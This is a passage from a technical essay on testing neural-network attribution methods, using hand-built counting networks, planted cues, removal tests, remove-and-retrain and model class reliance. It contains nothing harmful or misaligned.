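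Zhang and colleagues go further and design the data and the network together. In their main task, each image has a nearly black background and four patches in different colours, and the network must output the colour with the most pixels. The network detects each colour and then counts its pixels, using only standard neural-network operations.

The basic operation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For whole numbers, two layers of it can test whether *x* is greater than *i*:

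*I*₍>ᵢ₎(*x*) = ReLU( ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1) )

This gives 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. To detect an exact number *N*, the network subtracts the test for "greater than *N*" from the test for "greater than *N* − 1". If *N* = 127, an input of 126 passes neither test and gives 0. An input of 127 passes only the test for "greater than 126" and gives 1. An input of 128 passes both and gives 1 − 1 = 0.

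A colour on a screen is a set of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A shade of orange, for example, is (255, 127, 0). The network has one number detector for each value and combines them:

*C*(*r*, *g*, *b*) = ReLU( *I*₂₅₅(*r*) + *I*₁₂₇(*g*) + *I*₀(*b*) − 2 )

The result is 3 − 2 = 1 if all three values match and 0 if only two match. The network applies this detector to every pixel, producing a grid of ones and zeros for each colour.

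The network then adds up each grid. A convolutional layer normally multiplies the values in a small block by learned weights and adds the results. Here all the weights are 1 and the blocks do not overlap, so the layer adds the values in each block. For a grid of 6×6 pixels, a layer with 3×3 blocks produces a 2×2 grid of subtotals, and a second layer with one 2×2 block adds these to produce the total. The network's answer is the colour with the largest total, and a final step called softmax converts the totals into probabilities.

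Zhang and colleagues also made a version with less regular weights, so that it would look more like a trained network. Several sets of weights process each block, and the next layer combines their outputs. The weights can vary almost at random, and the network will count exactly as before as long as the contributions for each pixel add up to 1 (for example, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5).

The design has two properties that training cannot guarantee. Sensitivity means that adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output, and symmetry means that each coloured pixel changes it equally. Together they rule out a network that recognises a square by its corners. Zhang and colleagues can therefore write down the ideal attribution map, with 1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of the other colours and 0 for the background.

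### A second network and its size

Another of their networks counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by a fixed number, 30 by default, so an image with 100 white pixels gives 10. To find the remainder of 8 divided by 5, the network computes 8, 8 − 5 and 8 − 10, which ReLU turns into 8, 3 and 0. It then subtracts each number from the one before it to get 5 and 3, removes any 5, and keeps the 3.

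This network has 17 layers, ten for counting and seven for the remainder, and 675,033 parameters. ResNet-8, a small standard image network, has about 1.2 million. The hand-built network is therefore not trivially small, though a few lines of ordinary code could do the same task.

The remainder also helps expose flawed removal tests. Removing one white pixel always changes the answer, but removing 30 at once leaves it the same. An experimenter who tested only the removal of 30 pixels would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Zhang and colleagues therefore adapted the usual removal measures for this network, comparing outputs after each single-pixel removal.

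### A known rule still leaves choices

If we set the weights by hand, we know how the network works, but we still have to make further decisions to define an ideal map. In the white-counting network, for instance, a black pixel gets a score of 0 because the ideal map compares the image with an entirely black one. Yet turning that pixel white would change the count as much as turning a white pixel black. If we define reliance to allow either change, the network relies on every pixel in the image.

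The symmetry property also holds only for the totals, not for the final probabilities. Suppose the four colours have 60, 58, 40 and 30 pixels. Softmax gives the winner a probability of about 88%. One more pixel of the second colour lowers this to about 73%, while one more pixel of the third colour lowers it by about three billionths. The ideal map gives both pixels a score of −1, but a method that measures effects on the probability could reasonably give them very different scores. Zhang and colleagues measured the output after softmax for three of the methods they tested.

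These problems are less serious than not knowing the rule, because anyone can see the choices and calculate their consequences. But they mean that a method's low score may reflect a different choice of reference image or output rather than a mistake about the network.

### What a failure proves

A hand-built network may not behave like a trained one, so a method's success or failure on it may not predict how well the method works in practice.

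Zhang and colleagues answer with a definition. Let *F* be a class of networks, such as convolutional networks, and let *M* measure how well a method's map agrees with what the network uses. A method is faithful for the whole class, at a threshold γ, if

*M* ≥ γ for every network *f* in *F*

A score below the threshold on one network is enough to show that the method is not faithful for the class, but a pass on one network does not show that the method is faithful on the others. For this reason, they call their procedure a test and say that passing it does not establish faithfulness.

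How much a failure proves depends on what belongs to *F*. Most attribution methods are claimed to work on any network of a certain kind, and their formulas don't depend on how the weights were produced. A hand-built network is a fair counterexample to such a claim. Someone who claims only that a method works on trained networks can reject the counterexample, unless trained networks share the property that caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues used a standard architecture to make this rejection less plausible, but they concede that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones.

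The results suggest that passing a test on one network is poor evidence that a method will work on another. On the white-counting network, DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, was close to perfect for nearly all images. On the colour-counting network, it still found the relevant pixels but often confused those that supported the winning colour with those that counted against it. A test on the first network could not have revealed this confusion, because no pixel there has a negative score.

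A failure can also come from a method's settings. Integrated Gradients compares an image with a reference image and divides the difference in output among the pixels. On the colour-counting network, which in this version reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, the method failed at a threshold of 0.5 with a black reference and passed with the true background colour, though the two shades look almost the same to a person. With a trained network, nobody would have known which reference was right, so the low score would have been hard to explain. Being able to trace a failure to its cause is probably the best argument for building networks by hand.

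Zhang and colleagues applied the methods to VGG16, a network trained on photographs, to check whether the same faults occur in ordinary networks. DeepSHAP again gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This suggests that the fault is not limited to hand-built networks, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell which pixels VGG16 really uses, which was their reason for building a network by hand. Their designs cover only image networks with convolutional and fully connected layers, and they leave transformers, the design behind current language models, to later work.

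### Training first and reading the rule afterwards

The readable graph networks are a compromise because training chooses the rule but the experimenter can still inspect it. Müller and colleagues' decision trees were at least 99% accurate on six planted benchmarks, so making the networks readable did not require giving up performance. Inspection can even correct an accepted answer. Earlier researchers had taken a chemical group, NO₂, as the right explanation for which molecules in the MUTAG dataset cause mutations, but Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG has this group, so it cannot distinguish the classes.

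The trees replace the trained network, however, and may not copy it exactly. On a dataset of drug molecules, accuracy fell from 79% with the network to 75% with the trees, so some answers must have changed. The experimenter therefore knows the rule of the tree version and has to test attribution methods on that version. Many of the most common methods need gradients, which a tree's yes-or-no questions do not provide. Müller and colleagues also found it hard to fit trees to data with many features per node, and an image has far more features than their graphs.

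### How far the criticism reaches

Zhang and colleagues list the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues among those that do not guarantee that a network uses the intended features. This is only partly right for label reassignment. When a coin toss decides the labels, every network with 95% accuracy on new pictures must use the planted red and blue squares, even if the networks differ in other ways. The demonstration with central and edge objects does not apply here, because either object in those images was enough to identify the label.

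The criticism does apply to how the networks use the squares, because networks that all exceed the ceiling can use them differently. One may use the colour of the whole square and another only a single corner. A third may output "gull" if it detects red and "tern" otherwise, just as the graph network treated cycles as "not a house". Removing a blue square from a picture would not change this third network's output, but turning the square red would.

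BA2Motif shows that a network can rely on a planted motif without relying only on it. The experimenters generate the rest of the graph in the same way for both classes, so a network that ignores the motif can't do better than chance. A network that counts edges can, because replacing a cycle with a house adds an edge and changes its answer. But an extra edge far from the motif would have the same effect. The network's accuracy proves that it relies on the motif, but an ideal map that marks only the motif's nodes would be wrong.

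A trained network may use only part of the planted cue, and how much this matters depends on the score. Zhou and colleagues add up the attribution inside the planted region, so a map that highlights one corner of the square scores as well as one that highlights all of it. Zhang and colleagues also measure recall, the share of the relevant pixels' importance that a method finds. If a trained network used only one corner, recall would wrongly penalise a map that highlighted only that corner. To measure recall, an experimenter needs to know that every pixel in the region matters, and she cannot learn that from the network's accuracy.

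## Whether an accuracy drop shows reliance or an unfamiliar input

A removal test has to put something in the cue's place. To remove a tag from an X-ray, an experimenter can cover it with a grey box, replace it with black pixels, or restore the film behind it. If no training image had a grey box, the network may misclassify the altered X-ray because of the box, whether or not the tag mattered. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the training data.

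### A network that ignores the tag and still fails

Suppose again that every X-ray with a lesion has a tag and no other X-ray does. A network computes

score = 2 × lesion − 3 × box − 1

where "lesion" and "box" are 1 if the X-ray contains one and 0 if it does not. It answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The tag does not appear in the formula, so this network ignores it. The −3 is an accident that training never corrected, because no training image had a grey box. An X-ray with a lesion scores 1, but the same X-ray with a box scores −2 and becomes "negative".

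A second network answers "positive" if it detects a tag, and does not react to boxes. Half of the test X-rays have lesions.

| Test X-rays | Accuracy of the lesion network | Accuracy of the tag network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 100% |
| Grey box over the tag's corner | 50% | 50% |
| Same box elsewhere, lesion and tag visible | 50% | 100% |
| Tag erased, film behind it restored | 100% | 50% |

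An experimenter who tested only the box over the corner would conclude that both networks rely on the tag. She could also make the opposite mistake if the tag network responded to a grey box as it does to a tag. Covering the tags would then not change its answers on positive X-rays, and the network would seem not to rely on the tag.

### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Real networks make such errors. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions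 were unrelated to the original ones.

This also undermined a common test of explanations, in which researchers remove the patches that a method ranks highest and count how many predictions change. For ResNet-50, removing patches in random order changed predictions about as fast as removing them in the order ranked by LIME, a widely used attribution method.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example that closely resembles the lesion network. Their classifier correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class:

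bias = *D*ₖₗ(class frequencies on altered inputs ‖ class frequencies on clean inputs)

*D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the frequencies match and grows as they differ more. The lesion network's share of "positive" predictions falls from half to none, which gives a bias of 1 bit. The tag network also has a bias of 1 bit when the box covers the tag, but there the change correctly indicates reliance on the tag. In a planted-cue experiment, the measure is therefore useful only for edits that leave the cue unchanged.

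The choice of filling also matters. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removed patches from breast MRI scans and measured the area under the network's confidence curve, which is smaller when confidence falls faster. With patches removed in random order, the area was 0.512 when the network skipped the missing patches and 0.355 when black replaced them. The best attribution method beat random order by 0.176 with skipping but by only 0.009 with black. Their black was darker than anything in the test scans, and they think the strangeness of the altered scans probably hid the differences between methods.

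### Testing the tests on a hand-built network

With a trained network, nobody knows the correct ranking of attribution methods, so it is hard to tell how far strange inputs distort it. Zhang and colleagues could measure this on their colour-counting network. They added channels that respond to any pixel whose colour is neither a target colour nor the background:

*R* = ReLU(1 − Σᵢ *C*ᵢ)

Each *C*ᵢ is the detector for one known colour, so *R* is 1 only when no detector responds. Random connections carry *R* into the counting layers, where it can disturb the totals. On the intended images, *R* is always zero and the network counts exactly as before.

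They then ranked attribution methods by agreement with the ideal map, and again by three scores computed by altering pixels. Insertion adds pixels in order of their attribution, and Deletion removes them in that order. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output correlates with their total attribution. The table gives the correlation between each score's ranking and the true ranking from the ideal map, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

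| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unknown colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Misfires on unknown colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

With misfiring, the Insertion ranking was practically unrelated to the true one. Because Zhang and colleagues designed the misfiring, these figures don't indicate how large the effect is in trained networks. Even without misfiring (top row), the scores did not reproduce the true ranking, so unfamiliar inputs are only part of the problem.

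This network does not misfire when a pixel changes to the background colour or to another target colour. Edits are safe as long as they use only colours the network was built to handle.

### Whether the cause of the drop matters

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a drop in accuracy is not ambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing certain features changed that model's prediction. The usual view is that an experimenter cannot tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. They respond that a model familiar with the altered input would have had different training data, so it would be a different model.

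They still have another reason to object to strange inputs. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but a model's response to an input unlike its training data depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, an experimenter replaces it with BERT's special mask token and records the change in the prediction. The mask never appeared in this training, so the model did not learn from the data how to classify it. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 95% probability of being positive and happens to give the mask 50%. The word's importance is then 45 points. If a model from another training run gives the mask 90%, the importance is only 5 points, though both models learned the same thing about "superb".

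The reply is correct that the edit changed the lesion network's output, but the edit both removed a tag and added a grey box, and either could have caused the drop in accuracy. A model relies on the tag if its output depends on whether a tag is present or on which hospital's tag it is. A drop is clear evidence of this reliance only if the edit changes the tag in one of those ways and changes nothing else.

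### Choosing a replacement

The simplest remedy is to edit only the cue. An experimenter who planted the cue still has the original image, so she can use that image to remove the cue, or plant the other cue on it to swap them. Neither edit leaves a box or outline. Zhou and colleagues recommend using pairs of images with and without the artefact whenever it is known in advance. A hospital whose X-rays contain a metal token has no versions without the token, so it must reconstruct the part of the image behind it and may leave traces.

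**Control edits** can show whether such traces matter. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The markers that show the left or right side of the body differed in style between the positive and negative images. DeGrave and colleagues exchanged the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, and for comparison exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated

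*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of random exchanges and *r* is how many of them had a larger effect than the markers. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray, and none of the random exchanges lowered them more. For the negative X-ray they rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and only four random exchanges raised them more. This is good evidence for these two images. A random patch is likely to be less conspicuous than a white letter, however, so a stricter control would exchange something equally bright and sharp.

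**Filling with the average colour** can be used in cue-only tests, where the experimenter has to remove the content. Cutting the content out can give it away. Zhou and colleagues point out that a background with a dog-shaped hole still indicates a dog. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* places clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset on photographic backgrounds. To test the background alone, it fills the garment's area with the dataset's mean, so that no cut-out reveals the shape. This avoids an extreme colour, but if the fill follows the garment's edge, a flat coat-shaped area will still stand out against a photograph. The study instead covers the garment with a circle in one of its training procedures, which hides the outline but also more of the background.

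The same study has a test that assigns the cues at random in otherwise normal test images, so it requires no filling. Even in the training set with the strongest link, the cue matched the garment only 95% of the time, so about 1,000 of the 20,000 training images had a mismatched cue. The test therefore has many more mismatches than the training data, but it doesn't introduce a new kind of image.

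**Scattering tokens** does something similar for text. If special tokens occurred only in texts with the full shortcut, a model might treat any text with a token as a separate kind of input. Bastings and colleagues scattered single tokens through ordinary training texts, which helps prevent this. Deleting one token of a pair then leaves a kind of text that the model has seen in training. Scattering would not work for the single-token shortcut, because a token in a text with the wrong label would break the rule. Deleting that token is still safe, because it leaves an ordinary review, like five-sixths of the training data.

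**Making altered inputs familiar** is a more general solution. Jain and colleagues largely removed the bias in ResNet-50 by training it on images with half the patches blacked out. They also used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can omit some of them. It kept its predictions even without large parts of the image. Hase and colleagues trained language models on an extra copy of each text with most of its words removed. This reduced the drop in accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points. It also changed the measured quality of explanations. On one dataset, the same search method's score for finding all the important words fell from 55.8 to 31.6.

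Training on altered copies could change the reliance that a planted-cue experiment is meant to measure. Hase and colleagues' copies keep between 5% and 50% of the words, about 21% on average, so a one-word cue would be missing from nearly four in five. Since the copies keep their labels, the model would have to learn from the rest of the text, as networks learned to recognise dogs when some training dogs had no square. This does not happen when labels are set by coin toss, because the rest of the text cannot help predict them.

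Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They replace the class scores *z* with *Wz* + *b*, choosing *W* and *b* so that predictions on altered inputs match those on the clean originals. This takes little compute and often works as well as retraining. But if the alterations include removing the cue, the correction is fitted to undo the change in predictions that would reveal reliance. An experimenter would have to fit it on alterations that leave the cue intact.

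### Accuracy from a subset of features

Zhou and colleagues define a measure that blanks nothing. They want the accuracy a model would have if it knew only some features *F*, such as the planted square. They reject blacking out the rest of the image, since the model may behave unreasonably on the result. Instead, they treat the model as unable to tell apart any two inputs that have the same *F*:

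*a*(*F*) = P( *g*(*x*) = *y*′ )

Here *g*(*x*) is the model's answer to input *x*, and *y*′ is the label of a second input, drawn independently from the inputs that agree with *x* on *F*. To find *a*(square), the experimenter samples a picture with a red square, records the model's answer, and compares it with the label of another sampled picture with a red square.

If the square predicts the label perfectly, the two labels are always the same, so *a*(square) equals the model's ordinary accuracy, a result Zhou and colleagues call somewhat counter-intuitive. It holds even if the model ignores the square. For the X-rays, *a*(tag) is 100% for the lesion network, because any two tagged X-rays are both positive and the network classifies both as positive.

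This affects how they divide credit between the cue and the original content. They use Shapley values, which average what a group of features adds to accuracy when it comes first and when it comes second. With natural labels and perfect accuracy, the lesion network gets

credit for the tag = ½ × [(100 − 50) + (100 − 100)] = 25 points

The lesion also gets 25 points, so the tag receives half the credit even though the network never uses it. When labels are assigned by coin toss, the content alone gives 50% accuracy, and if the network has perfect accuracy, the cue correctly receives all the credit.

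With natural labels, no change to the formula could distinguish the lesion network from the tag network, because both classify every ordinary X-ray the same way. To tell them apart, the experimenter must either use X-rays of a kind that does not occur in the data or change the data to include them.

### Why complete reassignment makes swaps ordinary

Complete reassignment changes the data in this way, because it makes the square independent of the photograph:

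P(photograph, square) = P(photograph) × P(square)

If red and blue are equally common, swapping them leaves both factors the same, so the swapped pictures have exactly the same distribution as the unswapped ones. Nobody could tell from a picture alone whether its square had been swapped, so the earlier bound on accuracy after a swap needs no allowance for unfamiliar inputs.

With natural labels and a perfect cue, every gull has a red square and every tern a blue one, so each swapped picture has a combination that never occurred in training. Partial reassignment is an intermediate case. If a photograph keeps its label with probability *r*, the bird and the square disagree in a fraction 1 − *r* of ordinary pictures and a fraction *r* of swapped ones.

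| *r* | Bird and square disagree, ordinary pictures | Bird and square disagree, after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

At *r* = 0.9, a thousand training pictures would include about a hundred mismatches, so the combination would be familiar to the network. However, the network could have memorised those pictures instead of learning how to treat such cases.

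When labels are assigned by coin toss, swapping one planted cue for another produces a familiar kind of image, so unfamiliarity can't explain a drop in accuracy. Covering a planted square with a grey box produces an unfamiliar image however the labels were assigned. If only one class is marked, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with birds, removing the mark also produces a familiar image, because the other class consists of unmarked photographs.

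### When a drop is evidence of reliance

If the experimenter changes only the planted cue in the original image, any change in the output is reliance by definition, even if the new combination never occurred in training. But she can't infer from an unfamiliar combination how much the network depends on the cue in ordinary inputs. If no healthy lung in the training data had a tag, for example, the size of the drop measures only the network's behaviour on mismatched X-rays. When labels are assigned by coin toss, mismatched images are ordinary inputs, so the drop also measures the network's ordinary behaviour.

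If the edit also adds something, such as a box, a blur or a badly reconstructed patch of film, the researcher needs evidence that the addition did not cause the drop. Equal-sized edits elsewhere should have little effect. The direction of the errors also helps distinguish reliance from an unfamiliar input. If the model relies on a swapped cue, its predictions should move towards the new cue's class. This happened with both of DeGrave and colleagues' X-rays, where the predicted probability of a positive fell for one and rose for the other. The grey box moved the lesion network's answers only towards "negative", and the black patches moved ResNet-50's towards crossword puzzles.

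## What retraining without the cue can show

A grey box is unfamiliar only to a network trained on images without one. An experimenter can therefore cover the cue with a grey box in both the training and test data, train a new network from scratch, and compare its accuracy with the original network's. If the original scores 95% on X-rays with tags and the new one scores 70% on X-rays without them, the gap suggests, but does not prove, that the original relied on the tags.

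### Remove and retrain

The best-known version of this procedure tests attribution methods on ordinary photographs with no planted cue. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call this four-step version "remove and retrain" in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

1. Train a network, then use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
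3. Train a new network on the altered training images, from random starting weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A method scores well if accuracy falls quickly as the share grows. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting to average out chance differences.

Their results for random removal show why they retrain. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on unaltered images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network scored 0.5%, but a network trained on such images scored 63.53%. Most of the original network's loss of accuracy therefore came from the images being unlike its training data, not from lost information.

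Retraining removes this problem because the new network learns how to respond to whatever replaces the cue. If grey boxes were common in the training data, for instance, training would correct the lesion network's accidental response to them.

Removing the pixels ranked highest by any of three standard methods (the gradient method, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than random. How much these results count against the first three methods depends on what retraining measures.

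### Leaving out one variable

Statisticians apply the same idea to tables of data. Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, call their version leave-one-covariate-out, where a covariate is an input variable. They divide the data in two. On the first half, they fit one model with all the variables, μ̂, and another without variable *j*, μ̂₋ⱼ. On the second half, they calculate how much larger the error is without the variable:

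Δⱼ = |*Y* − μ̂₋ⱼ(*X*)| − |*Y* − μ̂(*X*)|

Here *X* is the input and *Y* the outcome. The next step is to test whether the average or median of Δⱼ is above zero. In one example with 200 observations and 500 variables, only five variables affected the outcome. The first model selected 17 variables, including those five. Leaving out any of the five clearly increased the error, while leaving out any of the other 12 made almost no difference.

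*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the general form for any loss ℓ:

ψⱼ = E[ ℓ(μ₋ⱼ(*X*₋ⱼ), *Y*) − ℓ(μ(*X*), *Y*) ]

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, ψⱼ is simply the fall in accuracy after retraining.

In the example with 500 variables, Lei and colleagues drew each variable independently, so none could stand in for another. When a cue is planted in data with natural labels, other features can stand in for it. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out that leave-one-covariate-out measures each variable's separate contribution and misses the value of a group. If a tag and a lesion both predict the label perfectly, leaving out either one does not lower accuracy, but leaving out both lowers it by 50 percentage points.

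### The new model is a different model

When the experimenter chooses the cue in advance, retraining uses nothing from the original network. The new network starts from random weights and learns from data without the cue, so its expected accuracy is the same whatever the original learned. Suppose the original follows one of the four X-ray rules (tag, lesion, tag OR lesion, tag AND lesion), each of which scores 100%. A network retrained without tags can learn to detect lesions and also score 100%. The two networks' accuracies would then match under all four rules, although three of the rules depend on the tag.

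Fisher and colleagues call the result of such a comparison "algorithm reliance", because the two models share only the training algorithm. They object that a measure computed from two models does not describe how much either one relies on a variable. In their simulation with two input variables, scrambling the first multiplied the original model's loss by 3.47. Scrambling it could not change the loss of the model retrained without that variable, so the ratio for that model was 1.

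Zhou and colleagues describe how this affects the grading of attribution methods. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each predict the label perfectly, and the original model uses only *x*₁. With two equally common classes, the accuracies are as follows.

| Feature removed | Original model | Model retrained without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 50% | 100% |
| *x*₂ | 100% | 100% |

Retraining gives the same score to a method that correctly attributes the prediction to *x*₁ and one that wrongly attributes it to *x*₂. The correct method gets no credit because the new model uses *x*₂ instead. Only the column for the original model distinguishes the two methods.

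Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one they set out to explain, and that redundant features can keep accuracy from falling. They argue that testing several levels of removal should expose the redundancy, because accuracy will drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. This would reveal redundancy in the data, but not which features the original network used. If an experimenter removes the tag and then the lesion, retrained accuracy falls when the lesion is removed, even if the original network never used it.

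Their own demonstration on artificial data has the same gap between data and model. Each input has 16 coordinates:

**x** = **a***z*/10 + **d**η + **ε**/10

The label depends on whether *z* is positive. Only four coordinates contain *z*, but all 16 contain the much stronger noise η. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 coordinates without *z* first. A linear model's accuracy soon fell if it was not retrained, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They treat the early fall as a false alarm, since those coordinates contain no information about the label.

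But the original model does rely on the 12 coordinates. A least-squares fit gives them weights that help cancel the noise they share with the other four, so deleting them disrupts the cancellation. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four alone. Both results are correct, because retraining tests which coordinates the task requires and deletion without retraining tests which ones this model uses.

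### What a fall in accuracy is worth

Let *p* be the original network's expected accuracy with the cue, *q* the retrained network's expected accuracy without it, and *c* the highest expected accuracy any network can reach without it. If *p* is greater than *c*, the original network must rely on the cue. When a coin toss decides the labels, the experimenter can calculate *c* and does not need to retrain, though doing so is a useful check on her work. With natural labels, *c* is unknown and *q* is an estimate of it.

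The retrained network's accuracy can underestimate the best accuracy possible without the cue, but it can't exceed it. If accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, either the original network uses the cue, or a network could reach 95% without it and retraining failed to find one. Retraining can fail because of an unlucky start, poor settings or a weak architecture. Training several designs carefully and using the best result makes this less likely. A large fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the original network relies on the cue, but it isn't proof, because no number of failed attempts can rule out a better network.

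The deletion must also leave the competing content intact. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blanked half of each photograph in a bird dataset and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they blanked random pixels and 28% when they blanked a single random rectangle, which can hide most of a bird. Likewise, a box that covers a tag and part of a lung could lower *q* even if the tag did not matter.

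If accuracy does not fall, the remaining features are enough for the task, but this does not show which features the original network used. Hooker and colleagues note that the removed input may have been uninformative to the model, or another input may have contained the same information. Accuracy alone does not show which explanation is correct.

The size of the fall from *p* to *q* also doesn't measure how much the original relied on the cue. If *q* has reached the ceiling, *p* − *q* is the least accuracy the original could lose if the experimenter scrambled the cue, but it could lose much more. For example, the tag network loses 50 points when she scrambles the tags, even though *p* − *q* is zero.

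### When the deletion gives the answer away

A retrained network can learn from marks left by removing the cue, which cannot happen when a removal test uses the original network. If only positive X-rays have tags and the experimenter covers each tag with a grey box, only positive X-rays will have boxes, so the new network can learn to predict the label from the box. Its accuracy will then not fall, even if the tag was the only useful feature in the original data.

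Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found this kind of leak in remove and retrain. They trained a network on black-and-white masks that marked which pixels an attribution method would remove from CIFAR-10 images, without any of the images' own colours. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They separate the sources of information with an identity:

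*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

Here *I* is mutual information, *C* is the class, *M* is the mask and *x*′ is the altered image. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the visible pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the information about the class that the mask itself carries. The third offsets the second only when the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. A flat fill makes the mask easy to recover, so the third term is close to zero and the altered image still contains the mask's information about the class.

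Rong and colleagues therefore fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With this filling, they ranked eight attribution methods in almost the same order with and without retraining. When they removed the most important pixels first, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.84, compared with 0.15 for a flat filling. They conclude that retraining is unnecessary with their filling. Someone who planted the cue can more simply retrain on the original images. If she no longer has them, she can cover the same corner in every image, tagged or not.

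A more basic weakness, identified by Song and colleagues, is that a method can improve its score without describing the network any better. Suppose the label equals *x*₁, while *x*₂ is random, and an attribution method names *x*₁ for some models and *x*₂ for others. Replacing its output with a rule that always names *x*₁ discards all information about the model, but it improves the score because deleting *x*₁ always removes everything that predicts the label. In practice, blurring an attribution map improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network.

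### Continuing from the original weights

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue that remove and retrain underrates good methods because useful information survives the deletion. Some comes from features the original network never used, and some from features with negative scores. Suppose wheels count more towards "truck" than towards "car", so a method correctly gives them a negative score in pictures of cars. If the highest-scoring features are removed first, trucks lose their wheels but cars keep them, so a new network can recognise cars by their wheels.

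They propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels, deleting the rest, and retraining only the network's last layer. In three small experiments, this ranked Integrated Gradients above two simpler gradient methods, as they expected from theory. That agreement is weak support for the benchmark, which is supposed to test such expectations. Freezing the earlier layers preserves much of the original network, but the retrained last layer works like a probe. If the frozen layers encode the lesion, the retrained layer can learn to use it, even if the original last layer used only the tag.

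*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) adapts retraining to graphs, where deleting edges easily produces inputs unlike the training data. It deletes the edges that an explanation method ranks highest, continues training the original network on the reduced graphs, and scores the method as 1 minus the new test accuracy. In tests of two kinds of graph network on six datasets, most explanation methods did no better than choosing edges at random.

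Amara and colleagues also use the score to check whether a planted motif is informative to the network. This check has the same limits as retraining on images. In the BA2Motif benchmark, deleting the motif leaves 20 edges in graphs of both classes, so the reduced graphs no longer predict the label. Accuracy should fall to chance whether the original network recognised the house motif or only counted its extra edge. They also warn that accuracy may not fall until all the correlated edges are removed.

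### What every good model must do

Retraining produces one alternative model, or a few. Fisher and colleagues consider all the models that predict about equally well. They choose a reference model and a tolerance ε, and keep every model in a given class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. A model *f*'s reliance on the cue, MR(*f*), is the ratio of its loss with the cue scrambled to its loss with the cue intact. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the models kept, from the lowest value, MCR₋, to the highest, MCR₊. If MCR₊ is low, no good model relies much on the cue. To infer reliance from accuracy, an experimenter needs MCR₋ to be high, which means that every good model relies heavily on the cue.

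Suppose half of all X-rays show a lesion, and a clerk records 2% of the labels wrongly at random. The loss is the share of mistakes, so the clerk's errors keep it above zero. In the first version of the data, the tag and the lesion always occur together. In the second, a coin toss decides each label before the experimenter adds the tags and the clerk makes the errors.

| Rule | Loss, natural labels | Ratio | Loss, coin-toss labels | Ratio |
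|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive if tag | 2% | 25 | 2% | 25 |
| Positive if lesion | 2% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Positive if tag OR lesion | 2% | 13 | 26% | 1.9 |
| Positive if tag AND lesion | 2% | 13 | 26% | 1.9 |

With natural labels, all four rules are equally accurate and the range runs from 1 to 25, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the tag. With coin-toss labels, only the tag rule falls within the tolerance of three percentage points.

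The result for coin-toss labels extends to every possible model. No model's accuracy with a scrambled cue can exceed the ceiling, so

MR(*f*) ≥ (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

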